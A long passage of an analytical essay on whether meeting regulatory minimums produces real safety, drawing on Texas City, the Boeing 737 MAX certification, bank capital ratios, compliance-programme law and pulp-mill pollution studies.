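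OSHA also used injury rates to help choose which workplaces to inspect, so a low rate made an inspection less likely even at a plant with serious hazards. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that this drew attention away from rare disasters. Between 1995 and March 2005, federal OSHA carried out no planned inspections of oil refineries under its main process-safety programme, although it inspected Texas City in 1998 under a local one. In the 20 years before the explosion, OSHA recorded ten deaths at the refinery and collected $77,860 in fines from it.

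The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked OSHA to inspect the plants with the highest risk of catastrophe, whatever their injury rates. By March 2025, the board had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations from the case (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2025). The one still open was addressed to OSHA.

### Safety paperwork

The consultants at Texas City also warned of a "check the box" mentality, in which staff completed a form and then stopped thinking about the risk. Investigators found several examples in the events before the explosion. Staff had checked off that overfilling the tower was not a credible danger, that the start-up instructions were current when they were out of date, and that the position of the trailers had been reviewed when nobody had done a significant analysis of the hazard.

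In *Safety Work versus the Safety of Work* (2019), the Australian safety researchers Drew Rae and David Provan distinguish what an organisation does in the name of safety, such as audits, meetings and forms, from whether the job itself is likely to hurt anyone. They theorise that these activities can persist without making the job safer because they also reassure managers and show outsiders that the organisation takes safety seriously. Claim B, that effort goes into passing the check, is a special case of this theory in which the outsider is an inspector.

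*Safety Clutter* (Rae, Provan and colleagues, 2018) describes how safety paperwork accumulates. Companies duplicate it, for example by making a contractor fill in the client's risk form as well as their own. They also apply precautions designed for dangerous jobs to all jobs, and write more detailed instructions than the work needs. Adding a form after an accident is easy, but removing one is hard because whoever removes it may be blamed for the next accident. American nursing-home rules grew in a similar way, but companies can add safety paperwork themselves without any new law.

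These papers offer concepts and examples, but they don't compare accident rates at workplaces with more and less paperwork. They therefore can't show how much harm clutter does or whether cutting it would make anyone safer. Some forms are useful. On Piper Alpha, a permit showing the night shift which valve was missing would have mattered a great deal if people had used it properly.

*An Ethnography of the Safety Professional's Dilemma* (2019), a later study by the same group, describes the conflict between the two kinds of activity, based on observations of safety staff at work. It is better evidence that the conflict exists than of how common it is.

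### Random inspections that reduced injuries

If compliance were only ritual, inspections would change a workplace's records but not its injuries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) tested this in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. They compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California's version of OSHA had randomly selected and inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen.

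The random choice matters because inspectors often visit after an accident, when injuries would probably fall the next year anyway.

Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces compared with the others, and the cost of injuries in medical bills and compensation for lost wages fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close.

Inspected employers may only have discouraged workers from reporting injuries. The study reduced this problem by using compensation claims rather than the records employers keep for inspectors, though employers can discourage claims too. The cost of injuries also fell by more than their number, whereas underreporting should have had the opposite effect because minor injuries are the easiest to hide. But the cost figure is less certain than the count because a few very expensive injuries can change it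 a lot.

Like the Gujarat experiments, the study measures the effect of enforcing minimum standards, not of having them. It also doesn't show whether workplaces already well above the minimum improved. It is still strong evidence against the more sweeping versions of claim B. Some effort may have gone into passing the inspection, but enough went into making the work safer to reduce injuries.

Extra inspections had much less effect in Gujarat, but plants there were already inspected about twice a year. A Californian workplace might go years without an inspection, so a single one, with possible fines and an order to fix what the inspector found, was a bigger change.

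The California result covers the kind of injury that the Texas City plant was good at preventing. Explosions are too rare to show up in a study of 818 workplaces, and a worker made ill by decades of solvent fumes may not file a claim until long after the study ended.

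## When regulators take conformity as proof of safety

Claim C is that outsiders take a pass as proof of safety. OSHA, for example, was less likely to inspect a refinery with a low injury rate, even though the rate did not indicate the risk of an explosion. The best-documented case comes from aviation, where regulators spend years checking each new design.

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, Lion Air flight 610 off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board. Between the two crashes, staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that had certified the MAX, reviewed the software that had pushed the first aircraft's nose down and found no breach of the rules.

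### How an airliner gets its certificate

A new airliner needs a *type certificate* from the FAA, which records that its design meets the airworthiness rules. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on which rules apply. The manufacturer then plans how to show that the design meets each rule, for example by calculation or flight test. Someone checks the evidence and makes a finding of compliance, and when all the findings are in, the FAA issues the certificate.

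Boeing employees often made the compliance findings for the MAX, because the FAA lets some manufacturers' engineers make findings on its behalf under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. After the second crash, the FAA asked a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign regulators to examine how it had certified the aircraft. The panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people and the FAA office overseeing it had 45, only 24 of them engineers. The office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's five aircraft programmes.

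Most aviation regulators delegate some certification work, and the panel did not think this made flying less safe, provided the regulator supervised it properly. On the MAX, the FAA at first let Boeing accept about 40% of the certification plans, and it delegated more as the project went on.

The MAX was also a modified version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Under the FAA's changed-product rule, a manufacturer has to reassess the parts it changes and those that the changes affect, but not the rest. The MAX therefore had to meet a mixture of rules from 1967 and later. The FAA also let Boeing leave out a modern alerting system that helps pilots deal with several faults at once, after Boeing argued that installing it would be impractical and expensive. The panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed-product rule. It thought the rule worked for separate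 changes but did not require anyone to examine their combined effect on the aircraft and its crew.

### Software that pushed the nose down

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which changed how it handled. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier models, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the air meets the wing. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight.

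The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, gives the most detailed account of how MCAS got through certification. In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. According to the minutes of their meeting, if they presented it as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing engineer authorised to act for the FAA agreed to this plan, and the committee found no evidence that the engineer told the FAA.

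In March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser about 2.5 degrees at a time at low speed, instead of 0.6. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

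Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to stop MCAS if it malfunctioned. Boeing assumed they would react within about four seconds, in line with federal guidance. But in 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that any of the four authorised engineers who knew of the test had told the FAA, and Boeing had no legal duty to report it.

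Those seconds matter because the stabiliser keeps moving until someone stops it. For one of the certification tests, Boeing used the three seconds that the rule specified and the ordinary electric trim speed of 0.2 degrees a second, so it tested the aircraft with its stabiliser 0.6 degrees out of position. MCAS moved the stabiliser faster, at 0.27 degrees a second, which is about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, and it can complete its full 2.5 degrees in ten seconds.

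Boeing also had to show that one kind of MCAS failure, which it classed as "hazardous", had a probability of no more than about one in 10 million per flight hour. It reduced its estimate by a factor of 1,000, arguing that the aircraft would seldom be in the relevant part of its flight range, so the failure itself could be as likely as one in 10,000. In the panel's view, this was not the industry's usual approach because the factor was meant for choosing flight tests.

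A reduction like that can decide whether one sensor is enough. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 flight hours. Software that relies on that sensor alone passes the one-in-10,000 test but misses the one-in-10-million test by a factor of 100. If the software acts only when two independent sensors agree, both have to fail in the same hour to trigger it wrongly, which happens about once in 10 billion hours. One of Boeing's authorised engineers asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

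### What the regulator checked

The FAA's engineers could not get a clear picture of MCAS from the documents they had. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had scattered the description of MCAS across several documents and had not updated some of them after the redesign. The safety analysis reached the FAA too late to influence the design. The FAA had at first kept the review of the MCAS system safety documents for itself but later delegated it to Boeing. The panel believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

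The FAA therefore relied on Boeing's engineers instead of examining MCAS closely itself, and there were reasons to doubt that those engineers were free to speak up. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a whistleblower gave to the House Transportation Committee, 39% of the authorised engineers who responded said they perceived undue pressure. Authorised engineers with concerns about a design were also supposed to try to resolve them inside Boeing before going to the FAA. The pollution board in Gujarat, by contrast, knew that its auditors' reports were unreliable.

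The clearest evidence for claim C comes from the months after the first crash. In February 2019 the FAA office that oversaw Boeing drafted a review of how Boeing had shown that MCAS met the rules. The draft reported no non-compliance and said that some questionable assumptions required no corrective action. The reviewers were checking whether Boeing had followed the rules, although the crash had raised the question of whether the rules were good enough. The FAA never finished the review because the second crash intervened.

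However, the FAA as a whole did not believe the aircraft was safe as it stood. In late 2018 its analysts forecast 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. Boeing was already rewriting the software, and in November the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for dealing with a runaway stabiliser. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that "pilots are part of the system". He said he didn't know the details of the forecast. The FAA seems to have kept the MAX flying more because it misjudged the risk over a few months than because it believed the certificate proved the aircraft safe.

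On 12 March 2019, two days after the second crash, the FAA's acting head said that its review "shows no systemic performance issues". By then regulators in China, Australia, Britain and several other countries had grounded the MAX. The FAA grounded it the next day, after Boeing showed the agency data on the similarities between the two flights.

### Was the aircraft compliant?

The committee's staff concluded that "a compliant airplane suffered from two deadly crashes in less than five months". If so, the MAX is a clear example of conformity without safety. The staff relied on Boeing and the FAA, which had both suggested that the certification met the rules. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* quotes the committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, calling that "mind-boggling". Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports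 that the committee's Republicans called the staff's report "partisan".

Christopher Hart, who chaired the international panel, wrote that regulations can't foresee every way in which complex systems interact, and that "compliance with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety". But the panel did not say that the MAX had complied. It asked the FAA to recheck whether the aircraft met the rules on automatic flight guidance, the flight manual and stall tests, and it said that Boeing's fragmented documents made compliance hard to assess.

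Other breaches came to light while the MAX was grounded. Some of its electrical wiring was too close together to meet the FAA's rules. The approved design included an alert to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but Boeing had delivered most of the aircraft with the alert not working. In a January 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA staff who decided how much training MAX pilots needed. A jury acquitted one of them in 2022.

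The MAX therefore supports claim C less clearly than the committee's phrase suggests. The rules had gaps, since they allowed the FAA to accept unrealistic reaction times. But the FAA also lacked information that Boeing had, and better rules would not have helped much if Boeing had still withheld it.

### New law, and four missing bolts

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. In its preliminary review of the redesign, the FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated commands as the second. The new software compares both sensors and pushes the nose down only once each time they indicate a problem.

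In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the individual Boeing engineers who act on its behalf and assign them advisers from its own staff. Managers who put undue pressure on these engineers face penalties, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems like MCAS. The FAA may not delegate decisions on a new and critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond.

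On 5 January 2024 a panel the size of a door blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel to repair some rivets and had not recorded it, so nobody checked that the bolts went back in. The investigators blamed Boeing's training and supervision and criticised the FAA's oversight.

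The design was sound in this case, but the aircraft did not match it. Since late 2019 the FAA had issued the airworthiness certificate for each new MAX itself, instead of leaving the job to Boeing, so a government inspector gave this one its final approval. That change did not expose the problem with the bolts, which interior panels would by then have hidden.

After the accident, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, then raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. It continued to delegate work to Boeing, renewing the company's authorisation for three years from June 2025. In September 2025 it again let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some new aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors.

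### Two banks with plenty of capital

Bank supervisors rely on the ratio of a bank's capital to its assets, with riskier assets weighted more heavily. Two well-known failures happened at firms with high ratios.

| | Lehman Brothers | Silicon Valley Bank's parent |
|---|---|---|
| Last reported capital ratio | About 11% | About 12% |
| Date of that figure | End of August 2008 | End of December 2022 |
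| Minimum at the time | 4% | 7%, including a buffer |
| Failure | 15 September 2008 | 10 March 2023 |

The two ratios use slightly different definitions of capital, but both were far above the minimum. Both firms still collapsed, Lehman about two weeks after the date of its last figure.

Lehman's ratio depended on the values it put on property and other assets that few people wanted to buy, and the firm relied on lenders who could withdraw within days. It had also made its balance sheet look smaller at the end of each quarter by recording some short-term borrowing as sales, about $50 billion of it in mid-2008. This lowered its reported leverage, which investors watched, but not the ratio in the table. The SEC supervised Lehman under a voluntary programme. When Bear Stearns, another firm in the programme, collapsed in March 2008, the SEC's chairman wrote that it had stayed well above the capital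 standard throughout and that the problem had been a loss of confidence. He was right about the numbers, but because Bear Stearns could meet the standard until the week it collapsed, the standard gave little warning.

Silicon Valley Bank's ratio left out a different risk, that rising interest rates would reduce the value of its bonds. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term government-backed bonds, which count as very safe because the borrower will almost certainly repay. Interest rates rose in 2022, and by the end of the year the bank's parent had about $15 billion of unrecorded losses on the bonds it planned to hold until they matured, against about $16 billion of shareholders' equity. The rules let it leave those losses out of the ratio as long as it did not sell the bonds. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

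The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, published its own review seven weeks later under Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. He concluded that the bank's managers had failed to manage basic risks, that supervisors had not appreciated how serious the weaknesses were, and that when supervisors did find problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. He also blamed looser rules that the Fed had adopted in 2019 and a less assertive style of supervision. The bank's own model had shown too much interest-rate risk. In April 2022 managers changed an assumption in the model, which reduced the measured risk, and kept the bonds. This resembles the way German banks understated their borrowers' risk.

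But the supervisors had not relied on the capital ratio alone. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. As at Grenfell Tower, officials knew about many of the problems and acted too slowly. Claim C fits the capital rule better than it fits the examiners, because the rule gave the examiners no reason to force the bank to raise capital.

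Two failures don't show that capital ratios are useless, because studying only failures can't show how common a fault is. In 2012, Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England compared about 100 large banks. They found that a simple ratio of capital to total assets, measured before the financial crisis, reliably predicted which banks would fail, but the ratio that gives riskier assets more weight did not. So a minimum can be informative, but the risk-weighted one apparently became less so when banks could influence how their risk was measured.

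### Courts that reward a compliance department

Judges and prosecutors also have to decide how much weight to give compliance. In several fields, American law reduces or removes a company's liability if it has an "effective" internal compliance programme, with elements such as a code of conduct, staff training and a hotline. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the legal scholar Krawiec argued that there was little evidence that these programmes reduce misconduct. She thought many were largely window-dressing.

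Krawiec argued that a court can easily check that a company has a code and a training course, but can seldom tell, especially after the event, whether they changed anyone's behaviour. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore copy the outward signs of an effective programme and reduce its penalty. She expected this to lead to too little deterrence and a lot of spending on programmes that may not work. Honest companies spend the money too, because they need the programme as protection if an employee breaks the law. She accepted that most managers sincerely want to prevent violations.

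An effective compliance programme can greatly reduce a company's fine under the federal sentencing guidelines, which base the fine partly on a culpability score. A company with a score of 5 and a base fine of $10 million would be fined between $10 million and $20 million. An effective programme takes three points off the score, which lowers the range to between $4 million and $8 million.

Courts almost never grant this reduction. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2022 that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced since 1992 had received it. This weakens Krawiec's argument for sentencing, but it may not do so elsewhere, because a company with an impressive programme may persuade prosecutors not to bring charges and so never reach a sentencing court.

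Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, and her colleagues found more direct evidence in a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on job discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges increasingly treated having an anti-discrimination policy or grievance procedure as a sign that the employer had not discriminated, without asking whether it worked. They were more likely to do this when the worker had little power. These rulings are an example of claim C, although court opinions can't show how many of those employers had discriminated.

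The rest of American accident law follows the opposite rule, an old one from common law. A court can find a company negligent even if it obeyed the relevant statute or regulation, provided a reasonable person would have taken more precautions. A jury can treat compliance as evidence of care, but not as conclusive proof. Ford's Pinto met the federal safety standards in force when Ford built it, but in 1981 a California appeal court upheld an award against Ford that included $3.5 million in punitive damages, after a Pinto's fuel tank burst into flames in a rear collision. A company that expects to be sued under this rule has a reason to aim above the regulatory minimum.

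The rule has exceptions. Congress and the Supreme Court have barred some lawsuits where a federal agency has approved the product in detail, as with certain medical devices. Some AI laws and proposals offer legal benefits to developers who follow recognised standards. Aircraft makers don't have general protection of this kind, since a federal appeals court held in 2016 that FAA certification does not by itself block a lawsuit over a defective design.

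The exceptions have some merit. A company that has done everything a competent regulator asked may find it unfair that a jury, looking back at one injury, can ask for more. If juries disagree, the company also cannot know in advance what is enough. This argument depends on the regulator having looked closely, which the FAA had not done with MCAS.

### Why flying is so safe anyway

If compliance regularly passed for safety, one would expect aviation to be dangerous, because few industries have more minimum standards. Instead it has one of the best records of any form of transport. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated the chance that a passenger would die in an accident or attack on a commercial flight anywhere in the world:

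| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39, and the safest period includes both Boeing 737 MAX crashes. This is strong evidence against the idea that minimum standards make an industry stop improving. It does not show that the standards caused the improvement, because jet engines, simulators and navigation equipment also got much better, and airlines lose customers when their planes crash.

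Aviation also has ways of finding hazards after standards have been met, including incident reporting. In December 1974 a TWA jet descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the news did not reach TWA. In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up a confidential system for pilots, controllers and mechanics to report mistakes. NASA runs it, so reports don't go straight to the regulator, and someone who promptly reports an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty.

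The Lion Air crash shows the danger of an incomplete report. The aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew how to cut power to the stabiliser. After landing, the captain wrote up several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the cut-off switches. The next crew, who didn't know about MCAS either, lost control.

The second institution is an independent investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board. It has been separate from the FAA since 1975 and can't write rules or fine anyone, so it has no certificates to defend. After the door-panel accident, it could criticise the FAA as well as Boeing. An agency that reviews its own approvals is in a weaker position to criticise them, as the draft review of MCAS suggests.

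The third is the mandatory fix. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition in a certified aircraft, it can issue an *airworthiness directive*, which requires every American operator to inspect or repair aircraft of that type, or change how it flies them. Certification is therefore provisional. But a directive helps only if it deals with the cause. The MAX's first directive, issued after the Lion Air crash, required a pilot procedure rather than a software repair, and the second crash followed four months later.

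Airlines and regulators have also worked together without new rules. In the late 1990s, an American group of airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA set out to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80% in ten years, and reported a fall of 83%. The group studied past accidents and chose the changes that would have prevented most of them, which its members adopted voluntarily. Some of these changes later became legal requirements, which raised the minimum for everyone else.

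These measures arrived around the same time, and nobody has separated their effects. But the same types of aircraft, certified to the same standards, have far worse safety records in some countries than in others, so certification alone can't explain the best records.

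## What decides whether firms go past the minimum

American paper mills mostly discharge less than half of what their permits allow, while companies that wanted to keep a lease off their balance sheet wrote it to fall just short of a 90% test. The difference probably comes from the conditions the two groups worked under rather than from their character, and there is some evidence on how each condition affects firms.

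### How exactly a firm can hit the line

A mill can't set its exact discharge in advance, so if regulators punish breaches, it needs to aim below the limit to allow for bad months. A company drafting a lease needs no such margin because it can settle the terms in advance. Finance chiefs also reported less aggressively when the accounting standard gave them no precise threshold to aim for.

*The Effect of Sanction Target on Managers' Compliance with Regulations* reports a laboratory experiment on how people behave when they can meet a requirement exactly. Huo and Sooy put 369 participants, mostly young students at a Canadian university, into groups of a manager, a coworker and an investor. The manager and coworker first played a slogan-guessing game together. Their firm then had a profit of 75,000 in play money, and the rule required the manager to pass all of it to the investor.

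The manager could pass on everything, 80% or nothing, and lost a quarter of whatever they kept. Passing on everything earned no extra money, passing on 80% earned a certain 11,250, and passing on nothing earned 56,250 before any fine. There was a 50% chance of an audit, but only managers who passed on nothing could be fined, by 30,000 in some groups and 75,000 in others. Even with the larger fine, passing on nothing earned the most on average.

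In some groups only the manager paid the fine. In others the coworker paid the same fine too, which Huo and Sooy used to represent a penalty on the whole firm.

| Manager's choice | Only the manager fined | Coworker fined too |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on everything | 23.5% | 9.1% |
| Passed on 80% | 47.1% | 70.9% |
| Passed on nothing | 29.4% | 20.0% |
| Average share reaching the investor | 61% | 66% |

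More than half of the managers chose exactly the level that the auditors enforced. In a pilot version that also offered 20%, 40% and 60%, hardly anyone chose those levels. This is a very clear example of claim A, that performance clusters at the legal minimum.

When the coworker was at risk too, fewer managers went past the enforced line. Huo and Sooy think the threat to the coworker let managers justify the 80% choice to themselves as protecting a colleague, even though it also took money from the investor. The managers' questionnaire answers fit this explanation. Those whose coworker was at risk expressed concern for the coworker, while the others expressed concern for the investor. The participants who played coworkers and investors expected the opposite result.

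Huo and Sooy conclude that punishing firms may lower the quality of compliance. The last row of the table, which is calculated from the other three, makes that less clear. The investor received slightly more on average when the coworker was at risk, because fewer managers took everything. That fall in outright violation was small enough to be chance, and the evidence for the fall in full compliance isn't much stronger. Full compliance fell by about eight managers out of 55, which passes the usual statistical test only because the researchers had predicted the direction of the change.

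The managers in the experiment were about 19 and earned around six dollars each. They paid the fine themselves in every group, so the experiment doesn't test how managers behave when a fine costs them nothing, as may happen in a real company. Every group also had the same minimum, so we can't tell from the results whether the generous managers would have given more, or the others less, without one.

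### Whether tougher enforcement widens the margin

When a state fined one paper mill, other mills in the state cut their discharges, including mills already far below their permit limits. One might expect mills in countries with tougher regulators to be cleaner in general.

Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton (2003), in *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance*, compared 14 pulp mills in Washington, Georgia, British Columbia, New Zealand and Australia that all used the same production technology. They interviewed managers at each mill in 1998 and 1999, and often regulators and local activists too. They also collected water pollution figures for the mills outside Australia.

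Mills under the same regulator differed from each other as much as mills under different ones. American mills were as likely to be in the dirtier half of the sample as in the cleaner half, even though American regulators have a reputation for imposing penalties and the other countries' regulators for negotiating. Managers at one company with mills in both the United States and Canada complained of an American "enforcement frenzy".

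This is consistent with the study of fines, in which a fine cut neighbouring mills' discharges of biochemical oxygen demand (BOD) by about 6%. The three pulp mills with the highest BOD released more than four times as much as the three with the lowest, and a 6% effect would be invisible among differences that large. Regulators in all these places could punish a mill that ignored its permit, so the comparison is between stricter and milder enforcement. It is little guide to places like Gujarat, where plants slightly over the limit seldom faced the harshest penalties.

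In *Social Licence and Environmental Protection*, Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002) also compared discharges with permits at nine American and Canadian mills. The mills released 38% of their permitted BOD on average, the same figure as in the much larger American sample, with a range from 18% to 85%. Part of the gap arose because firms built treatment plants with spare capacity so that a breakdown would not cause a violation. The researchers compare this to driving 5 mph below the speed limit on a well-policed road.

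If every mill aimed for its permit limit, a mill with twice the allowance should discharge about twice as much. The correlation between permitted and actual discharge was only 0.46 for BOD and 0.30 for suspended solids. With nine mills, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so these figures don't prove that permits made no difference, but they do suggest that something else accounts for much of the variation in discharge.

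### What the neighbours can smell

The three researchers thought pressure from people outside government was a large part of what decided whether mills went past the minimum. Managers at many of the mills talked about a "social licence", meaning that a mill needed the public's acceptance as well as the regulator's. One manager said, "We have to continuously convince the public we have a right to exist."

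The best illustration is a pair of mills in the same American state, which Kagan and colleagues call TS and JF. TS stands on the waterfront of a fairly large city, in view of downtown offices, and its environmental manager met local campaign groups two or three times a month. When a pipe burst and white foam spread over the bay, TS shut the mill, put a barrier around the foam, and phoned the regulator and the community. JF is the main employer in a small town miles from the nearest large city, and few people complained apart from some owners of holiday homes. TS was among the best in the sample on BOD and JF among the worst, although JF's parent company was larger and had better profit margins than most in the sample.

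A single pair of mills could differ for many reasons. TS had been just as visible under its previous owner, which was notorious for its lack of concern for the local environment. Another mill, in New Zealand, responded to a Greenpeace campaign with court injunctions and its own publicity drive, and it had the worst figures in the sample for BOD and solids. Kagan and colleagues could not find a way to measure the pressure on each mill, so they could not estimate its effect.

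The interviews are better evidence of what outside pressure is about. Managers at a mill called AK were proudest of cutting odour complaints from more than 300 a year to about 50. They did it with a $13 million system that, they told Gunningham and colleagues, no law required. Managers at a mill called PW worried about the steam from their chimney, which drivers could see from a busy road. The steam was 99.5% water, and the managers expected no economic benefit from condensers, but they thought condensers would protect the mill's standing with the public.

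These mills went past the minimum on things that people could see or smell. The researchers also had figures for nine mills on chlorinated compounds, which include dioxins and can build up in the food chain. JF had by far the worst figures, and the next three were TS, PW and AK. Yet TS and PW were among the three lowest mills for BOD, and AK was among the three lowest for solids. Kagan and colleagues describe TS's record on chlorinated compounds as reasonable. Still, a firm that goes beyond the law to please its neighbours may not be doing so for the pollutants that are dangerous.

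Outsiders can press a firm about an invisible danger once somebody has measured it. In November 1988, tests found dioxins in shellfish near a mill in British Columbia, and Greenpeace later organised a boycott of chlorine-bleached paper in Germany. The mill rebuilt its plant and became one of the lowest dischargers of chlorinated compounds in the sample. An American mill that made pulp for nappies discharged the least, and it had European customers who worried about dioxin. The other American mills sold mostly at home and did worse than average on these compounds.

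Municipal treatment plants in three American states also fit this pattern, raising their discharges when monitoring of the surrounding water declined. The study of these plants had a control group, which the pulp-mill study lacked.

Governments can make outside pressure stronger or weaker. New Zealand gave individuals a legal right to object when a mill wanted to vary its permit. One mill received 169 submissions, and 32 people spoke at the hearings. British Columbia published a list of firms with environmental violations, and a manager there said the public was more demanding about it than the agencies were. By contrast, a Canadian mill left unsightly effluent drying on a river bank because it judged that a local group had no legal or political means of hurting it.

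None of this replaces a legal minimum. *Building Better Compliance*, a response published by the Texas Law Review, points out that the largest falls in the pulp mills' pollution, of 80% to 90%, came from regulation. It adds that where studies find an effect of social pressure, the effect is often modest. Regulation and social pressure are hard to separate, though, because campaigners also get rules changed. British Columbia tightened its limits in 1989, a few months after the shellfish findings, and in 1991 it ordered mills to stop discharging chlorinated compounds by the end of 2002.

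Competition also limits how far a firm can go. The Canadian mill that had promised to lead on chlorine-free bleaching gave it up after losing too much money on it. Champion, an American company, spent $330 million on its mill in Canton, North Carolina, and cut chlorinated discharges far below what the federal rule eventually required. Pulp prices then fell while the mill's costs were much higher than its competitors', and Champion sold it in 1999.

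### Managers who want to go further

Managers under similar pressure responded differently, so Kagan and colleagues sorted the mills into five management styles, from "Environmental Laggards" through "Reluctant Compliers", "Committed Compliers" and "Environmental Strategists" to "True Believers". They classified each mill by how actively its managers looked for environmental information, how they responded to outside demands, and how far they had built environmental care into daily routines such as training and audits.

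Management style predicted a mill's pollution better than its country or its company's finances did. The correlation between style and performance was 0.76 for BOD, 0.66 for solids and 0.57 for chlorinated compounds. Among seven American mills with data on chemical spills, those classed as True Believers had none in 1998 or 1999. The researchers also followed six mills from 1990 to 1999. The three classed in the top two types improved on all 12 measures of BOD and solids, while the three from the compliant types improved on only three.

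The correlations probably exaggerate the effect of attitude. The researchers judged each style partly from what managers said they had done about pollution, and mills that have done more about pollution usually pollute less. Money matters too, as mills whose parent companies had been more profitable in the early 1990s tended to have more ambitious styles later (a correlation of 0.62). With 14 mills, the researchers could not statistically separate the effects of attitude and money.

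A regulator can't order a firm to put a True Believer in charge. But if most industries have some committed managers, a rule can help them by forcing less willing competitors to spend money too. Kagan and colleagues think this is one of the main ways regulation helps the firms that go furthest past the minimum.

### Old standards and standards about to change

When a standard no longer fits the danger, firms may or may not go beyond it. Many organisations covered by American digital security rules say they do. In *Above and Beyond*, Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022) surveyed 40 security professionals online, in sectors such as government, healthcare and education. Only ten thought complying with the rules protected their organisation from most threats, and 37 said their organisation had added protections they believed the rules didn't require. The most common was a second proof of identity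 at login.

Ten of them named emerging threats as a gap in the rules. One wrote that published standards "serve only to resolve known or historic issues". Twelve mentioned sophisticated attacks, and seven mentioned insiders, meaning people who already have access to the systems.

The most common reason for going past the minimum was an earlier security incident, which more than half of the respondents mentioned. A healthcare manager said the organisation had installed the anti-virus software its rules called for, suffered a breach anyway, and then bought tools that monitor for suspicious behaviour.

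Firms often have a more direct interest in protecting customer data than in limiting pollution. A company that loses its customers' data suffers embarrassment and cost within weeks, while a river carries a mill's waste to other people. In American workplaces, where solvent limits date from around 1970, an illness may appear decades after the exposure, and the employer may never pay for it. Many of the safety staff in the trade-magazine survey used no limit stricter than the legal one. Old limits therefore seem to do the most harm where firms don't bear the consequences, though neither survey was designed to test this.

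The security survey can't show how common it is to exceed the rules. Of 100 respondents, Stevens and colleagues dropped 41 as unqualified and 19 who didn't finish, and the rest had chosen to take part in a study about going beyond compliance. They ticked measures on a list, and the researchers could not always tell whether a standard already required a given measure. An organisation can also exceed a rule in one place and break it in another. One respondent said that organisations very often don't implement even the basic controls well.

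Some of the extra effort was also for show. Three respondents said that adding measures after an incident, even unrelated ones, signalled that the security team was taking action. Another said that a team's success can weaken its case for funding: "If you have perfect security, you obviously don't need your whole budget". Ritual compliance can evidently continue above the minimum, aimed at senior managers instead of inspectors.

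Some firms go past the current minimum when they expect it to rise. Kagan and colleagues were struck by how often pulp mills had made their big investments in response to rules that were still pending or only anticipated. At one American mill, discharges of solids dropped rapidly before regulators issued its new permit in November 1995. Mills in British Columbia had until the end of 2002 to stop discharging chlorinated compounds, but the highest discharge from any mill had already fallen from 6 kilograms per ton of pulp in 1991 to 0.72 by 1998.

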